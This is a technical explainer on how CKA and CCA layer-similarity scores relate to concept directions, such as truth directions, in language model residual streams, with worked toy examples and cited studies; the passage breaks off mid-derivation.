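# Why high whole-layer CKA or CCA similarity says little about individual concept directions

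## What do CKA and CCA compare, and what is a concept direction?

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) and canonical correlation analysis (CCA) are statistical methods for measuring how similar two neural network layers are. Each method takes the numbers that the two layers produce on the same inputs and returns a single score, usually between 0 and 1. Researchers use these scores to compare layers within one network, copies of a network that started training from different random values, and networks of different design. Other researchers look within a single layer for individual concepts, such as whether a sentence is true or whether a skin photograph carries a timestamp. Many of these concepts appear to lie along a direction in the layer's space of values, and people use the directions to monitor models and to change their behaviour. Neighbouring layers usually get a high similarity score,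 but whether a high score means that a direction found in one layer will also work in the next depends on what the score compares.

### From sentences to a table of numbers

A transformer, the type of network behind current language models, splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes transformers in terms of this running sum, called the residual stream. The vector after layer 15 is therefore the vector after layer 14 plus what layer 15 added, in the same coordinate system.

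To study a layer, a researcher picks a token position and records the stream there for many inputs. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, ran short true and false statements through Meta's LLaMA-2 language models. In the 13-billion-parameter version, they recorded the vector at the punctuation mark that ends each statement, after layer 15. One of their datasets contains 1,980 statements of the form "x is larger than y", which give 1,980 vectors per layer. Stacking a layer's vectors as rows gives the $n \times d$ activation matrix $X$, with one row per input and one column per coordinate. The researcher then centres $X$ by subtracting each column's mean, which removes the part of the activation that all inputs share and leaves the differences among them.

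Some summary quantities of $X$ recur in everything that follows. The covariance matrix $\Sigma = X^\top X/(n-1)$ describes how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are the principal components, perpendicular directions ranked by how much variance they carry, and its eigenvalues $\lambda_1, \lambda_2, \dots$ are those variances. For a unit vector $v$, the variance share is the fraction of the layer's total variance that lies along $v$, and the participation ratio is the effective number of dimensions the layer uses:

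$$p(v) = \frac{v^\top \Sigma v}{\sum_i \lambda_i}, \qquad R = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}.$$

A layer with ten equally strong principal components and nothing else has $R = 10$. If one component is much stronger than the rest combined, $R$ is close to 1, however many coordinates the layer has.

### The direction of a concept

For a yes-or-no concept the simplest estimate of its direction is the difference between two averages. With $\mu_+$ the mean activation over inputs that have the concept and $\mu_-$ the mean over inputs that lack it, the concept direction is

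$$v = \frac{\mu_+ - \mu_-}{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_- \rVert}.$$

Marks and Tegmark estimated the truth direction from this difference. A toy example with four statements and two coordinates shows the arithmetic. Its activations are invented, and each column already has mean zero.

| Statement | Truth | Earlier layer | Later layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | true | (3, 1) | (3, 1.4) |
| Nine is larger than two | true | (−3, 1) | (−3, −0.2) |
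| Paris is in Peru | false | (3, −1) | (3, −1.4) |
| Two is larger than nine | false | (−3, −1) | (−3, 0.2) |

In the earlier layer, the true statements average (0, 1) and the false ones (0, −1). The difference is (0, 2), so the truth direction is (0, 1), the second coordinate axis. The first coordinate separates statements about cities from statements about numbers. Topic has nine times as much variance as truth, so truth's share of the variance is $p = 0.1$ and the participation ratio is $R = 100/82 \approx 1.2$.

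The estimate depends on the inputs as well as on the layer. A concept has to be contrasted with something, and the choice is often less obvious than true against false. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* (2026) gives the example of positive sentiment. Praise for a film can be contrasted with scorn for it or with a neutral remark about its running time, and the activation statistics change with the choice. Even when the contrast is fixed, the direction can depend on the sentences used. At layer 12 of the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, Marks and Tegmark found that the axis separating true from false statements about cities was roughly perpendicular to the axis for the same statements with a "not" inserted. Comparing "the truth direction" of two layers therefore requires using the same dataset for both.

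### Where a concept lies and how to read it best

Many researchers instead train a probe, a linear classifier that predicts the concept from the activation, and use its weight vector as the concept direction. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) describes the truth direction as the normal to a plane that separates true from false statements, which is a probe's weight vector. Because this vector is fit to predict the concept rather than to measure how the average activation changes with it, it can point in a very different direction from the difference in means.

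Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explained the discrepancy for brain recordings. Suppose one channel records a signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and another records only the heartbeat. The signal then lies along (1, 0), but a probe reads it best by subtracting the second channel from the first, with weights (1, −1). The probe weights the second channel as heavily as the first, even though it contains none of the signal, because subtracting it cancels the heartbeat. Haufe and colleagues call the direction along which the signal appears the pattern, and the weights that extract it the filter.

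Their second example allows a check by hand. Two classes have means (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0), and within each class the data have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_w = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The optimal linear classifier has weights $w \propto \Sigma_w^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which here are proportional to (1, 2). The probe thus gives twice as much weight to the coordinate on which the classes do not differ, and its weight vector is 63 degrees from the concept direction (1, 0). Its output still correlates with the class label at 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first coordinate alone. Multiplying the weights by the covariance matrix recovers the concept direction, since $\Sigma_w (1, 2)^\top = (0.42, 0)^\top$.

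The same gap appears in trained networks. Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, planted known concepts in three image datasets: a timestamp on some of the melanoma photographs in a skin-cancer dataset, extra brightness in some hand X-rays, and class-defining body parts on synthetic birds. They then compared each estimated direction with a ground-truth direction derived from pairs of images with and without the concept. Across all 13 convolutional layers of an image classifier, and on all three datasets, the difference in means aligned better with the ground-truth direction than the weights of a support vector machine, a common linear classifier, did. The classifier weights separated the two groups of images better, as expected, since they were fitted to do so.

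Probe weights depend on the concept and on everything else that varies in the layer, so their direction can change between layers when only that other variation has changed. If the heartbeat disappeared from the first channel in Haufe's example, the best weights would change from (1, −1) to (1, 0) while the signal stayed where it was. The difference in means doesn't have this problem, but it does pick up any other feature that differs between the two groups of inputs.

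### Linear CKA, step by step

Let $X$ and $Y$ be the activation matrices of two layers on the same $n$ inputs, possibly with different numbers of columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) introduced a form of linear CKA for comparing networks. Computing it takes three steps.

The first is to centre the columns of both matrices. The second is to form the Gram matrices $K = XX^\top$ and $L = YY^\top$. The entry $K_{ij}$ is the inner product of the activations of inputs $i$ and $j$ in the first layer: large and positive if the two inputs lie in the same direction from the average, negative if they lie on opposite sides. Both tables have $n$ rows and $n$ columns whatever the widths of the layers, so one can set them side by side. The third step treats each table as a long list of $n^2$ numbers and takes the cosine of the angle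 between the lists:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

Linear CKA is 1 if the two Gram matrices agree up to an overall scale. It therefore compares relations between pairs of inputs and doesn't directly compare the layers' coordinates.

They come back on rewriting the numerator. Each Gram entry is a sum over coordinates, $K_{ij} = \sum_a X_{ia}X_{ja}$ and $L_{ij} = \sum_b Y_{ib}Y_{jb}$. Multiplying the two and summing over all pairs of inputs gives

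$$\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} \Big(\sum_i X_{ia} Y_{ib}\Big)\Big(\sum_j X_{ja} Y_{jb}\Big) = \sum_{a,b} \Big(\sum_i X_{ia} Y_{ib}\Big)^2 = \lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of squared entries. For centred data the inner sum is $n-1$ times the covariance between coordinate $a$ of one layer and coordinate $b$ of the other. Up to that factor, which cancels in the ratio, the numerator of CKA is the sum of all squared covariances between the coordinates of the two layers. The denominator normalises it by the same quantity computed within each layer:

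$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\lVert Y^\top X \rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X \rVert_F \, \lVert Y^\top Y \rVert_F}.$$

The four statements make a short exercise. In the order of the table, their Gram matrices in the earlier and the later layer are

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 10 & -8 & 8 & -10 \\ -8 & 10 & -10 & 8 \\ 8 & -10 & 10 & -8 \\ -10 & 8 & -8 & 10 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad L = \begin{pmatrix} 10.96 & -9.28 & 7.04 & -8.72 \\ -9.28 & 9.04 & -8.72 & 8.96 \\ 7.04 & -8.72 & 10.96 & -9.28 \\ -8.72 & 8.96 & -9.28 & 9.04 \end{pmatrix}.$$

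Multiplying $K$ and $L$ entry by entry and adding up the products gives 1301.76. The squared entries of each matrix sum to 1312, so linear CKA is 1301.76/1312, or 0.992. The coordinates give the same numerator more quickly. The products of the two layers' topic coordinates sum to 36, the products of their second coordinates sum to 2.4, and the cross terms are zero, so the numerator is $36^2 + 2.4^2 = 1301.76$. Topic contributes 1296 of that total.

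The name "CKA" covers several variants that can give different scores. *A Framework for Standardizing Similarity Measures in a Rapidly Evolving Field* (Cloos, Yang and Cueva, 2024) uses 12 names to distinguish the variants found in five code packages. These differ in the kernel (the function that measures how alike two inputs are), the estimator and the final scaling, and their scores varied widely on the same pair of datasets. Kornblith and colleagues got similar results with linear and nonlinear kernels in most of their experiments, and used the linear version by default.

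### Canonical correlations and Procrustes similarity

CCA starts from the columns. It looks for a weighted sum of the coordinates of one layer and a weighted sum of the coordinates of the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. It then looks for the next best pair, under the condition that each new sum is uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its own layer, and continues until the narrower layer has no dimensions left. The $i$-th canonical correlation is

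$$\rho_i = \max_{w_i,\, s_i} \ \mathrm{corr}(X w_i, \, Y s_i).$$

Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, describe how to compute all the canonical correlations at once. They whiten each layer, which means rescaling it to have equal variance in every direction, and take the singular values of the covariance matrix between the whitened layers, $\Sigma_X^{-1/2}\,\Sigma_{XY}\,\Sigma_Y^{-1/2}$. In the four-statement example, the coordinates within each layer are uncorrelated, so whitening just divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. The topic coordinates give $36/\sqrt{36 \cdot 36} = 1$ and the second coordinates give $2.4/\sqrt{4 \cdot 4} = 0.6$.

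There are several ways to turn the list of correlations into one number. Mean CCA is the plain average of the $\rho_i$, here $(1 + 0.6)/2 = 0.8$. Some researchers average the squares instead, which gives 0.68. *SVCCA* (Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues, 2017) introduced singular vector CCA (SVCCA), which discards the weakest principal components of each layer, usually keeping enough to account for 99 per cent of the variance, and then computes mean CCA on the components it keeps. Projection-weighted CCA uses a weighted average. If $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum from the first layer, scaled to unit length, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$, the weight is $\alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$, so a pair counts for more if its weighted sum accounts for more of the layer's original activity. In the example the weights are 6 for topic and 2 for the second coordinate, and the score is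 $(6 \cdot 1 + 2 \cdot 0.6)/8 = 0.9$.

Procrustes similarity asks how well one layer fits on top of the other after the best rotation or reflection $Q$, with no stretching allowed. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey that puts these measures into one notation, give the size of the leftover mismatch as

$$\min_Q \lVert XQ - Y \rVert_F^2 = \lVert X \rVert_F^2 + \lVert Y \rVert_F^2 - 2\lVert X^\top Y \rVert_*,$$

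where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of the singular values. Dividing the last norm by the sizes of the two layers turns the distance into a cosine between 0 and 1, which the survey lists as normalised Bures similarity.

| Layer score | Formula | Value for the four statements |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | $\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2 \,/\, (\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F \lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F)$ | 0.992 |
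| Procrustes similarity | $\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_* \,/\, (\lVert X\rVert_F \lVert Y\rVert_F)$ | 0.96 |
| Projection-weighted CCA | $\sum_i \alpha_i \rho_i \,/\, \sum_i \alpha_i$ | 0.90 |
| SVCCA, 99 per cent cut | mean of $\rho_i$ after dropping weak components | 0.80 |
| Mean CCA | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i$ ($k$ = width of the narrower layer) | 0.80 |
| Mean squared CCA | $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \rho_i^2$ | 0.68 |

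Six correct similarity scores for the same pair of layers range from 0.68 to 0.99. They vary because the measures differ in how much weight they give weak coordinates and in which transformations of a layer leave the score unchanged.

### What the measures were made for

Neuron 17 in one network has no reason to correspond to neuron 17 in a copy that started from different random values, so comparing the two networks neuron by neuron is useless. Raghu and colleagues wanted a quick measure that avoided this problem and worked across different layers and networks, so they treated a layer as the space of functions that its neurons span on a dataset. They used SVCCA to compare layers during training with their final state. Layers near the input settled first, which suggested that freezing the lower layers early could reduce the computation needed for training.

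One of their experiments computed the CCA similarity between each layer of an image classifier and the output score of a single class. It covered five ImageNet classes: a fire engine and two pairs of similar dog breeds. The network became sensitive to the fire engine at an earlier layer than to the dogs. Because a class score is a single column, CCA gives only one correlation, which measures how well a linear readout of the layer can reproduce that score, so the method is in effect a probe. Averaging over many canonical pairs removes this link to a particular concept.

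In 2018, Morcos and colleagues objected to using the plain average of canonical correlations. When they compared a layer during training with its own final state, many of the correlations kept changing well after the network's accuracy had levelled off. They interpreted the directions that were still changing as noise that the task did not need, and introduced projection weighting to keep them from lowering the score. They again used the measure to compare whole networks, and found that groups of five networks trained on correctly labelled images became more similar to one another in their later layers than groups trained on shuffled labels.

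Kornblith and colleagues introduced CKA in 2019 because earlier similarity scores failed a simple test. They trained ten copies of a ten-layer image network from different random starts, then used each measure to match every layer of one copy to the most similar layer of another. With a good measure, the matched layers should be at the same depth. They were 99.3% of the time with linear CKA, 11.1% with projection-weighted CCA and 1.4% with mean CCA. The gap was much smaller on transformers, where all the measures did passably. Kornblith and colleagues also proved that CCA cannot tell layers apart once the layers have as many independent coordinates as there are inputs, which is common with wide networks and modest datasets.

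Success therefore meant matching layer to layer. None of the three papers set out to test whether a given concept keeps its direction, and a few large principal components can be enough for a score to pass the matching test. Any fault lies in what people infer from the scores. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of the use of similarity scores in neuroscience, notes that the designers of CKA, Procrustes and related scores never meant them to establish that two systems work by the same mechanism.

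### Three meanings of "the concept is preserved"

The inference is also hard to assess unless "preserved" is defined. It can mean that the concept keeps the same direction. Two layers of one residual stream share coordinates, so the cosine between their concept directions measures this. Two networks do not share coordinates, so their directions can be compared only after a map aligns them. In the four-statement example, the later layer's true statements average (0, 0.6) and its false ones average (0, −0.6). The direction is therefore (0, 1), as in the earlier layer, and the cosine is 1, although the gap between the averages has shrunk from 2 to 1.2.

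A weaker requirement is that some linear probe can still read the concept, even if its direction has changed. This is closest to what CKA and CCA measure. Harvey and Lipshutz (2024) showed in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* that both scores amount to the average agreement between the best linear readouts of two layers over a range of possible tasks. Classifying statements as true or false is one such task. In the example's earlier layer, the second coordinate alone separates the true statements from the false ones. In the later layer, no straight line separates them, because the segment joining the two true statements crosses the segment joining the two false ones at (−2.25, 0). No linear probe can therefore classify all four statements correctly, even though linear CKA is 0.992 and the direction has not turned.

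Finally, preservation can mean that the concept has the same effect on the output. A layer may encode information that later layers do not use. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, with the example of a résumé-screening model that may represent an applicant's gender without basing its score on it. Testing whether a model uses information requires an intervention. Marks and Tegmark gave LLaMA-2 a prompt ending in the false claim that Chicago is in Canada, replaced the residual-stream vector at one position and layer with the vector from a run in which the city was Toronto, and measured how far the model's output shifted from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". When they intervened with the directions found by different probes, the difference-in-means directions influenced the model's answers more than the logistic-regression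 directions, although both kinds of probe classified statements with similar accuracy.

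## Why do neighbouring layers usually score high?

In current language models, linear CKA between one layer and the next usually exceeds 0.9. Training accounts for only part of this. A transformer layer adds an update to its input, so its output resembles its input whatever the layer has learned. The score also depends on which inputs the researcher chose and how many.

### Reported scores

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers within single image classifiers, using the CIFAR-10 test set of small photographs. In a 66-layer convolutional network, more than half of the layers were very similar to the last one. This high similarity was a sign that the network was deeper than it needed to be. Linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving in accuracy less than halfway through the network, and the whole network was less accurate than a ten-layer version, at 91.3 against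 93.9 per cent.

More recent work gives figures for language models. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, ran 10,000 passages of educational web text through sixteen models. They averaged each layer's vectors over the tokens of a passage, so that each passage gave one row of the activation matrix. The mean CKA over neighbouring layers ranged from 0.856 to 0.988. Seven of the models show the spread:

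| Model | Layers | Coordinates | Mean CKA of neighbouring layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 768 | 0.856 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 48 | 3,840 | 0.910 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 24 | 2,048 | 0.954 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.964 |
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.973 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 5,120 | 0.973 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 32 | 4,096 | 0.988 |

Usama and Jung (2026), in *Beyond Adjacent Layers*, counted the pairs of layers with a CKA of at least 0.8 in thirteen language models, using 512 text samples. Of the 417 neighbouring pairs, 403 reached that level. Distant layers often did too. In the 36-layer SmolLM3-3B, 555 of the 595 non-neighbouring pairs had a CKA of at least 0.8.

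Both surveys used CKA rather than CCA. Gahtan and colleagues also cite a 2024 result by Razzhigaev and colleagues, who found Procrustes similarity above 0.99 between neighbouring layers. *On the Importance of Hidden-State Refinement in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) similarly reports higher CKA between nearby layers than between distant ones in LLaDA-8B, which generates text by filling in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right.

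Some papers instead use the plain cosine between an input's vectors in two layers. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) reports cosines above 0.95 in the later layers. These cosines are not directly comparable with CKA because the vectors are not centred, so a large component that all inputs share raises the cosine.

Neighbouring layers that score relatively low are mostly near the two ends of a network. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found three groups of layers in Pythia-6.9B: the first three, the final one and everything between. CKA was relatively high within a group and relatively low between groups, so the score for neighbouring layers drops between the third and fourth layers and again between the last two. In Pythia-2.8B the early group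 had only two layers.

An average over neighbouring pairs can hide such a drop. Llama-3.1-8B has 31 neighbouring pairs with a mean score of 0.964, but thirty pairs at 0.996 and one at zero would give the same mean. Anyone who wants to carry a concept direction from one layer to the next needs the score for that pair.

### A small addition to a large vector

Let $X$ be the centred activation matrix before a layer and $F$ the centred matrix of what the layer adds, so that the next layer's matrix is $Y = X + F$. Its Gram matrix is

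$$L = YY^\top = XX^\top + XF^\top + FX^\top + FF^\top.$$

The first term is the old Gram matrix $K$, and the other three are the change. Let $\varepsilon = \lVert F\rVert_F/\lVert X\rVert_F$ be the relative size of the update. The Frobenius norm of $XF^\top$ is at most the largest singular value of $X$ times $\lVert F\rVert_F$. That singular value is at most $\lVert K\rVert_F^{1/2}$, and $\lVert K\rVert_F = \lVert X\rVert_F^2/\sqrt{R}$, where $R$ is the participation ratio of the earlier layer. Together these give

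$$\frac{\lVert L-K\rVert_F}{\lVert K\rVert_F} \le \delta, \qquad \delta = 2\varepsilon R^{1/4} + \varepsilon^2 R^{1/2}.$$

If $\delta$ is below 1, the CKA, which is the cosine between $K$ and $L$, is at least $\sqrt{1-\delta^2}$. For an update a tenth the size of the stream, this lower bound is 0.978 when one component dominates ($R \approx 1$) and 0.90 when $R = 16$.

The bound covers the worst case, where the update opposes the existing activations as effectively as possible. Updates unrelated to those activations lower CKA much less. If $F$ is uncorrelated with $X$ and spreads its variance over the same directions in the same proportions, CKA is $1/(1+\varepsilon^2)$. If $F$ is uncorrelated with $X$, lies entirely in directions where $X$ has no variance, and has the same participation ratio as $X$, CKA is $1/\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^4}$.

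| Relative size of update | Guaranteed CKA, $R \approx 1$ | Unrelated update, same directions | Unrelated update, unused directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.978 | 0.990 | above 0.999 |
| 0.2 | 0.898 | 0.962 | 0.999 |
| 0.3 | 0.724 | 0.917 | 0.996 |
| 0.5 | no guarantee | 0.800 | 0.970 |

In the last column, a layer can add entirely new information at half the size of the existing activations and still score 0.97 against the previous layer. Similarly, in the four-statement example from the previous section, the difference between the two layers is 28 per cent of the size of the earlier layer, and the Gram matrix changes by 12.5 per cent. CKA is still 0.992, even though this update made true and false statements linearly inseparable.

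Small differences between neighbours can add up over many layers. Gahtan and colleagues analysed the case where every layer adds an update of the same size and shape, uncorrelated with the others. The CKA between the stream after $i$ updates and after $j$ updates, with $i < j$, is then exactly $i/j$. Layers 1 and 2 score 0.5, layers 31 and 32 score 0.97, and layers 1 and 32 score 0.03. Neighbouring early layers score lower only because the running sum is still small.

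Updates in real models are sizeable. In the six models for which Gahtan and colleagues report it, the average ratio of the update's norm to that of the resulting stream ranges from 0.54 in a 12-layer model to 0.18 in a 64-layer one. In OLMo-2-1B the ratio is 0.50. An unrelated update of that size in the same directions would give a CKA of about 0.75, yet the model's mean is 0.972. The comparison is rough because it uses averages, but it suggests that the updates are far from unrelated. The CKA between successive updates averaged 0.60 to 0.85 in these models. When the researchers built reference models with the measured update sizes, the real layers were still more alike than the reference layers. When they added the measured similarity between updates, the reference layers became more alike than the real ones.

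They also tested the role of the running sum directly, in a 12-layer transformer trained on the text of Shakespeare one character at a time. They multiplied the running sum by a factor $\gamma$ before each addition. Each layer makes two additions, one from attention and one from its feed-forward part, so with $\gamma = 0.25$ only a sixteenth of the incoming vector remains after each layer. Mean CKA between neighbours fell from 0.96 at $\gamma = 1$ to 0.95 at 0.75, 0.84 at 0.5 and 0.52 at 0.25. The two smallest values of $\gamma$ also prevented the network from learning anything beyond how common each character is, so we can't tell from this experiment what a working network with a weak running sum would score.

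Kornblith and colleagues found related evidence in a 62-layer residual image classifier. Activations recorded after each block's residual addition resembled one another, but those recorded inside the blocks did not.

### Very large activations

In many language models, a few coordinates, or the whole vector at one token, are far larger than the rest. The extreme cases, called massive activations, often occur at the first token of the text. Gahtan and colleagues found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the vector at the first position reaches 310 times the usual norm after layer 2.

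Because CKA centres the activations, a huge activation affects the score only if it varies between inputs. Averaging over tokens can create that variation when passages differ in length. If the first token's activation vector is 310 times as long as each of the others, it adds about 0.6 times the length of an ordinary token's vector to the average of a 512-token passage, but 1.2 times to that of a 256-token passage. Differences in passage length then produce a strong component in the activation matrix.

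Such a component can raise or lower the score, because CKA squares the covariances. Suppose that 50 directions have variance 1 each and one further direction has variance 50. If two layers share the large direction but have unrelated values in the other 50, their CKA is $2500/2550$, or 0.98, although half of the variance has been replaced. If instead the large direction is present only in the second layer and the other 50 are unchanged, CKA is $50/\sqrt{50 \cdot 2550}$, or 0.14. A large component that persists over many layers therefore produces a long run of high scores, with a sudden drop where it appears or disappears.

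Both effects occur in trained models. Gahtan and colleagues report effective depth, the reciprocal of the average CKA over all pairs of layers, including each layer with itself. When their figures are converted back to average CKA, removing the strongest principal component from every layer lowers the average from 0.88 to 0.81 in OLMo-2-7B and raises it from 0.68 to 0.84 in Llama-3.1-8B. Scaling every token's vector to the same length before averaging raises average CKA to 0.88 in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 0.44 to 0.78 in Gemma-3-12B. Massive activations were therefore lowering the overall similarity between layers in those two models.

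Plain cosine similarity is more easily dominated by a few coordinates because it lacks the centring step. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) tests this by deleting the one, three or five coordinates that contribute most to the cosine and checking how well the remaining similarities track the originals. It also repeats an earlier analysis of transformer layers with and without these "rogue dimensions" and finds the results extremely sensitive to them.

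### Inputs that are alike from the start

Two photographs of a blue sky have similar pixels, and two passages about chemistry share many words. If two layers roughly preserve such similarities among the inputs, their Gram matrices will resemble both that of the raw data and each other.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) demonstrated the problem in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, using 20 CIFAR-10 images and the first layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier. They made two random networks by adding strong noise to every weight of a trained one. The CKA was 0.99 between the two random networks and 0.95 between the trained network and a version fine-tuned on CIFAR-10, although one would expect the second pair to have much more in common.

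Their correction treats input similarity as a confounder, a common cause that makes two things agree. It computes the Gram matrix $K^0$ of the raw inputs and finds the multiple of it that best fits each layer's Gram matrix by least squares. Then it subtracts that multiple:

$$K' = K - \hat\alpha K^0, \qquad \hat\alpha = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}K^0_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (K^0_{ij})^2}.$$

After also removing negative eigenvalues, the method applies the ordinary CKA formula to the two corrected matrices. The random pair's score dropped from 0.99 to 0.43 and the trained pair's from 0.95 to 0.72, so the trained pair now scores higher, as expected. Twenty images are very few for a layer with thousands of coordinates, so some of the original 0.99 probably came from small-sample bias instead.

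A larger test supports the correction in the earlier part of the network. Cui and colleagues trained 50 networks on CIFAR-10 and compared each with one trained on ImageNet, a larger image collection, to test whether the similarity exceeded what random networks produce. In the fourth of eight blocks, ordinary CKA showed above-random similarity for either none or 28 per cent of the trained pairs, depending on how the researchers made the random networks, while corrected CKA showed it for all of them. From the fifth block onward, neither version showed it for more than 4 per cent.

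Deconfounded CKA measures how similar neighbouring layers of one model are beyond what both inherit from the inputs. The correction can subtract too much, because it also removes agreement on any concept that is already visible in the raw inputs and preserved by both layers.

### More coordinates than inputs

Ordinary CKA is also too high when there are few inputs. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random matrices. When both have $n$ rows and $d$ columns, it simplifies to

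$$\mathrm{CKA} \approx \frac{d}{d + n + 1}.$$

With 10,000 inputs and 1,024 coordinates, the formula gives 0.093, the value Gahtan and colleagues measured for unrelated Gaussian matrices of that size. With 512 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, it gives 0.89.

The bias comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Entry $K_{ii}$ is the squared length of input $i$'s activation, so it is positive in every layer. In a wide random layer, the activations of different inputs are nearly perpendicular, so the off-diagonal entries are comparatively small. Two such Gram matrices are similar because the diagonal entries dominate in both.

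The debiased estimator removes this contribution. Let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the Gram matrices with their diagonals set to zero, and $\mathbf{1}$ a column of ones. The numerator of CKA becomes

$$H(K,L) = \frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\sum_{i,j}\tilde K_{ij}\tilde L_{ij} + \frac{(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \mathbf{1})(\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde L \mathbf{1})}{(n-1)(n-2)} - \frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde K \tilde L \mathbf{1}\right],$$

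and debiased CKA is $H(K,L)/\sqrt{H(K,K)\,H(L,L)}$. The last two terms in the brackets do the centring without bringing the diagonal back in. Unrelated layers now score close to zero, and slightly negative values are possible.

Murphy and colleagues used ordinary and debiased CKA to compare the layers of two image classifiers with brain recordings of people looking at photographs. They then shuffled the recordings so that they no longer matched the photographs. Shuffling hardly changed ordinary CKA. The shuffled and unshuffled scores were equal for magnetic recordings (MEG), and the unshuffled score was only slightly higher for brain scans (fMRI). Debiased CKA was zero for shuffled data and slightly positive for the correctly ordered fMRI scans.

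How much this bias matters for language models depends on the effective number of dimensions. If a layer's variance is uneven, the same calculation for Gaussian data gives a bias of roughly $R/(R+n)$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and the participation ratio $R$ replaces the number of coordinates. A layer with 4,096 coordinates but $R = 10$ would have a bias of only 0.02 at 512 inputs. Usama and Jung's use of 512 samples therefore doesn't by itself invalidate their counts, although a debiased score would settle whether bias affected them. At larger sample sizes, the correction makes little difference. When Gahtan and colleagues switched to an unbiased estimator on seven models, the ratio of effective depth to number of layers changed by at most 0.002.

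CCA whitens each layer first, so uneven variance does not protect it from high scores between unrelated layers. For unrelated layers with 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 inputs, mean squared CCA is about 0.41. With 512 inputs, the score is 1 for any two layers of full rank, in line with the proof by Kornblith and colleagues described earlier.

### How much of the score comes from training?

An untrained copy of a model shows how much similarity comes from the architecture and inputs alone. Gahtan and colleagues measured effective depth in trained models and in copies with random weights, using the same passages. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average CKA over all pairs of layers works out at 0.90 with random weights and 0.68 after training, so training made the layers less alike. In Qwen3.5-4B it rose from 0.67 to about 0.9, and in OLMo-2-13B it barely changed, from 0.87 to 0.85. Different random weights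 gave almost identical results within each of these models, so the changes are not due to chance. You can't tell from a high score alone whether training raised or lowered it.

Training a base model to follow instructions can also leave the similarity among its layers almost unchanged. Across three models, this training changed the ratio of effective depth to number of layers by at most 0.002, although it is meant to change how a model responds.

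Evidence about learned content comes from the difference between the scores of a trained model and its untrained copy, computed on the same inputs with a debiased estimator. Even that difference reflects whatever varies most across the chosen inputs. The language-model surveys averaged over all the tokens of web passages, whereas Marks and Tegmark found the truth direction in activations at the final punctuation mark of short statements. A score from the surveys may not hold for the activation matrix Marks and Tegmark used.

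## Can a concept direction turn while the layer score stays at 1?

A concept direction can turn by any angle while the layer score stays at 1, because rotating a layer doesn't change CKA or Procrustes similarity, and applying any invertible linear map to it doesn't change CCA. Concept directions in trained language models do turn with depth, often by tens of degrees per layer. How much this matters depends on whether the concepts turn together, and on whether someone wants to use a direction at a layer other than the one where they estimated it.

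### Changes that leave the score at 1

Suppose the later layer is a rotated and rescaled copy of the earlier one, $Y = cXQ$, where $c$ is a positive number and $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, so that $QQ^\top = I$. Its Gram matrix is

$$YY^\top = c^2\,XQQ^\top X^\top = c^2\,XX^\top.$$

The factor $c^2$ cancels in linear CKA, so the score is 1. The corrections from the previous section make no difference, because debiased and deconfounded CKA also start from the Gram matrices.

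The concept direction does change. If $v$ is the difference-in-means direction in the earlier layer, the same calculation in the later layer gives $Q^\top v$. The cosine between the two is $v^\top Q v$, which can range from 1 to −1 depending on $Q$. With $Q = -I$, every activation changes sign, so a detector that flagged true statements in the earlier layer would flag false ones in the later layer, while CKA would still be 1.

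CCA allows more. Let $Y = XA$, where $A$ is any invertible matrix. For every set of weights $w$,

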